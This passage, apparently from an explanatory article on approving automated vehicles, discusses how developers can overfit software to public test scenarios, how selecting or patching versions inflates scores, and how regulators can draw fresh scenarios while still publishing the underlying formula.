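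If the exact weights are unknown, a rough estimate of each bug's frequency is often enough to rank the bugs. The estimate for the hesitation would have to be wrong by a factor of 20 before the hesitation ranked above the cut-in.

### Tuning to a known test

Once a test set is public, a developer can improve a vehicle's score without making it correspondingly safer. The EU regulation illustrates its cut-in formula with a table of six speed differences, from 10 to 60 km/h in steps of 10. If an authority tested only those six, a developer could adjust the braking at each one until the vehicle passed, and the vehicle might still brake too late at 25 km/h. The formula applies at every speed difference, so the authority can also test 25 km/h.

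Scores on public tests can overstate how well software drives even when nobody cheats. Suppose a team has 20 versions of its software, each of which would pass 90% of all possible scenarios but fails in different ones. If the team runs all 20 on the same 100 public tests and releases the version with the best score, that score will be about 95% on average, purely by luck. The released version will still fail in 10% of new scenarios.

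Repairs can have the same effect. If the vehicle fails 10 of the 100 public tests and the engineers patch exactly those 10 situations, it scores 100% while hardly improving anywhere else. If it still fails 10% of new scenarios of the same kind, an assessor who runs 29 of them has a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the assessor would need about 30,000 scenarios for the same chance, so detecting crude tuning takes far fewer new tests than confirming a high level of safety.

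A guidance proposal from UN negotiations, reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs, discusses varying the scenarios a manufacturer has tested to check that its evidence is representative. Assessors might change the starting conditions, parameter ranges or environment, and might test what the vehicle does as it leaves its operational design domain. Another proposal, also on GlobalAutoRegs, would let assessors run these confirmatory tests in simulation.

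These variations work only if the manufacturer doesn't know them in advance, and each loses some of its value once the manufacturer has seen the result and changed the software. But if the authority keeps every test secret, it is hard for manufacturers to know what they have to achieve, or for outsiders to check that it treats manufacturers equally. The authority can avoid much of this conflict by publishing the formula and drawing new concrete scenarios for each assessment. It would still have to choose between drawing them in expected proportions, to estimate a failure rate, and giving more weight to those near the limit, to find out whether the vehicle breaks the rule.
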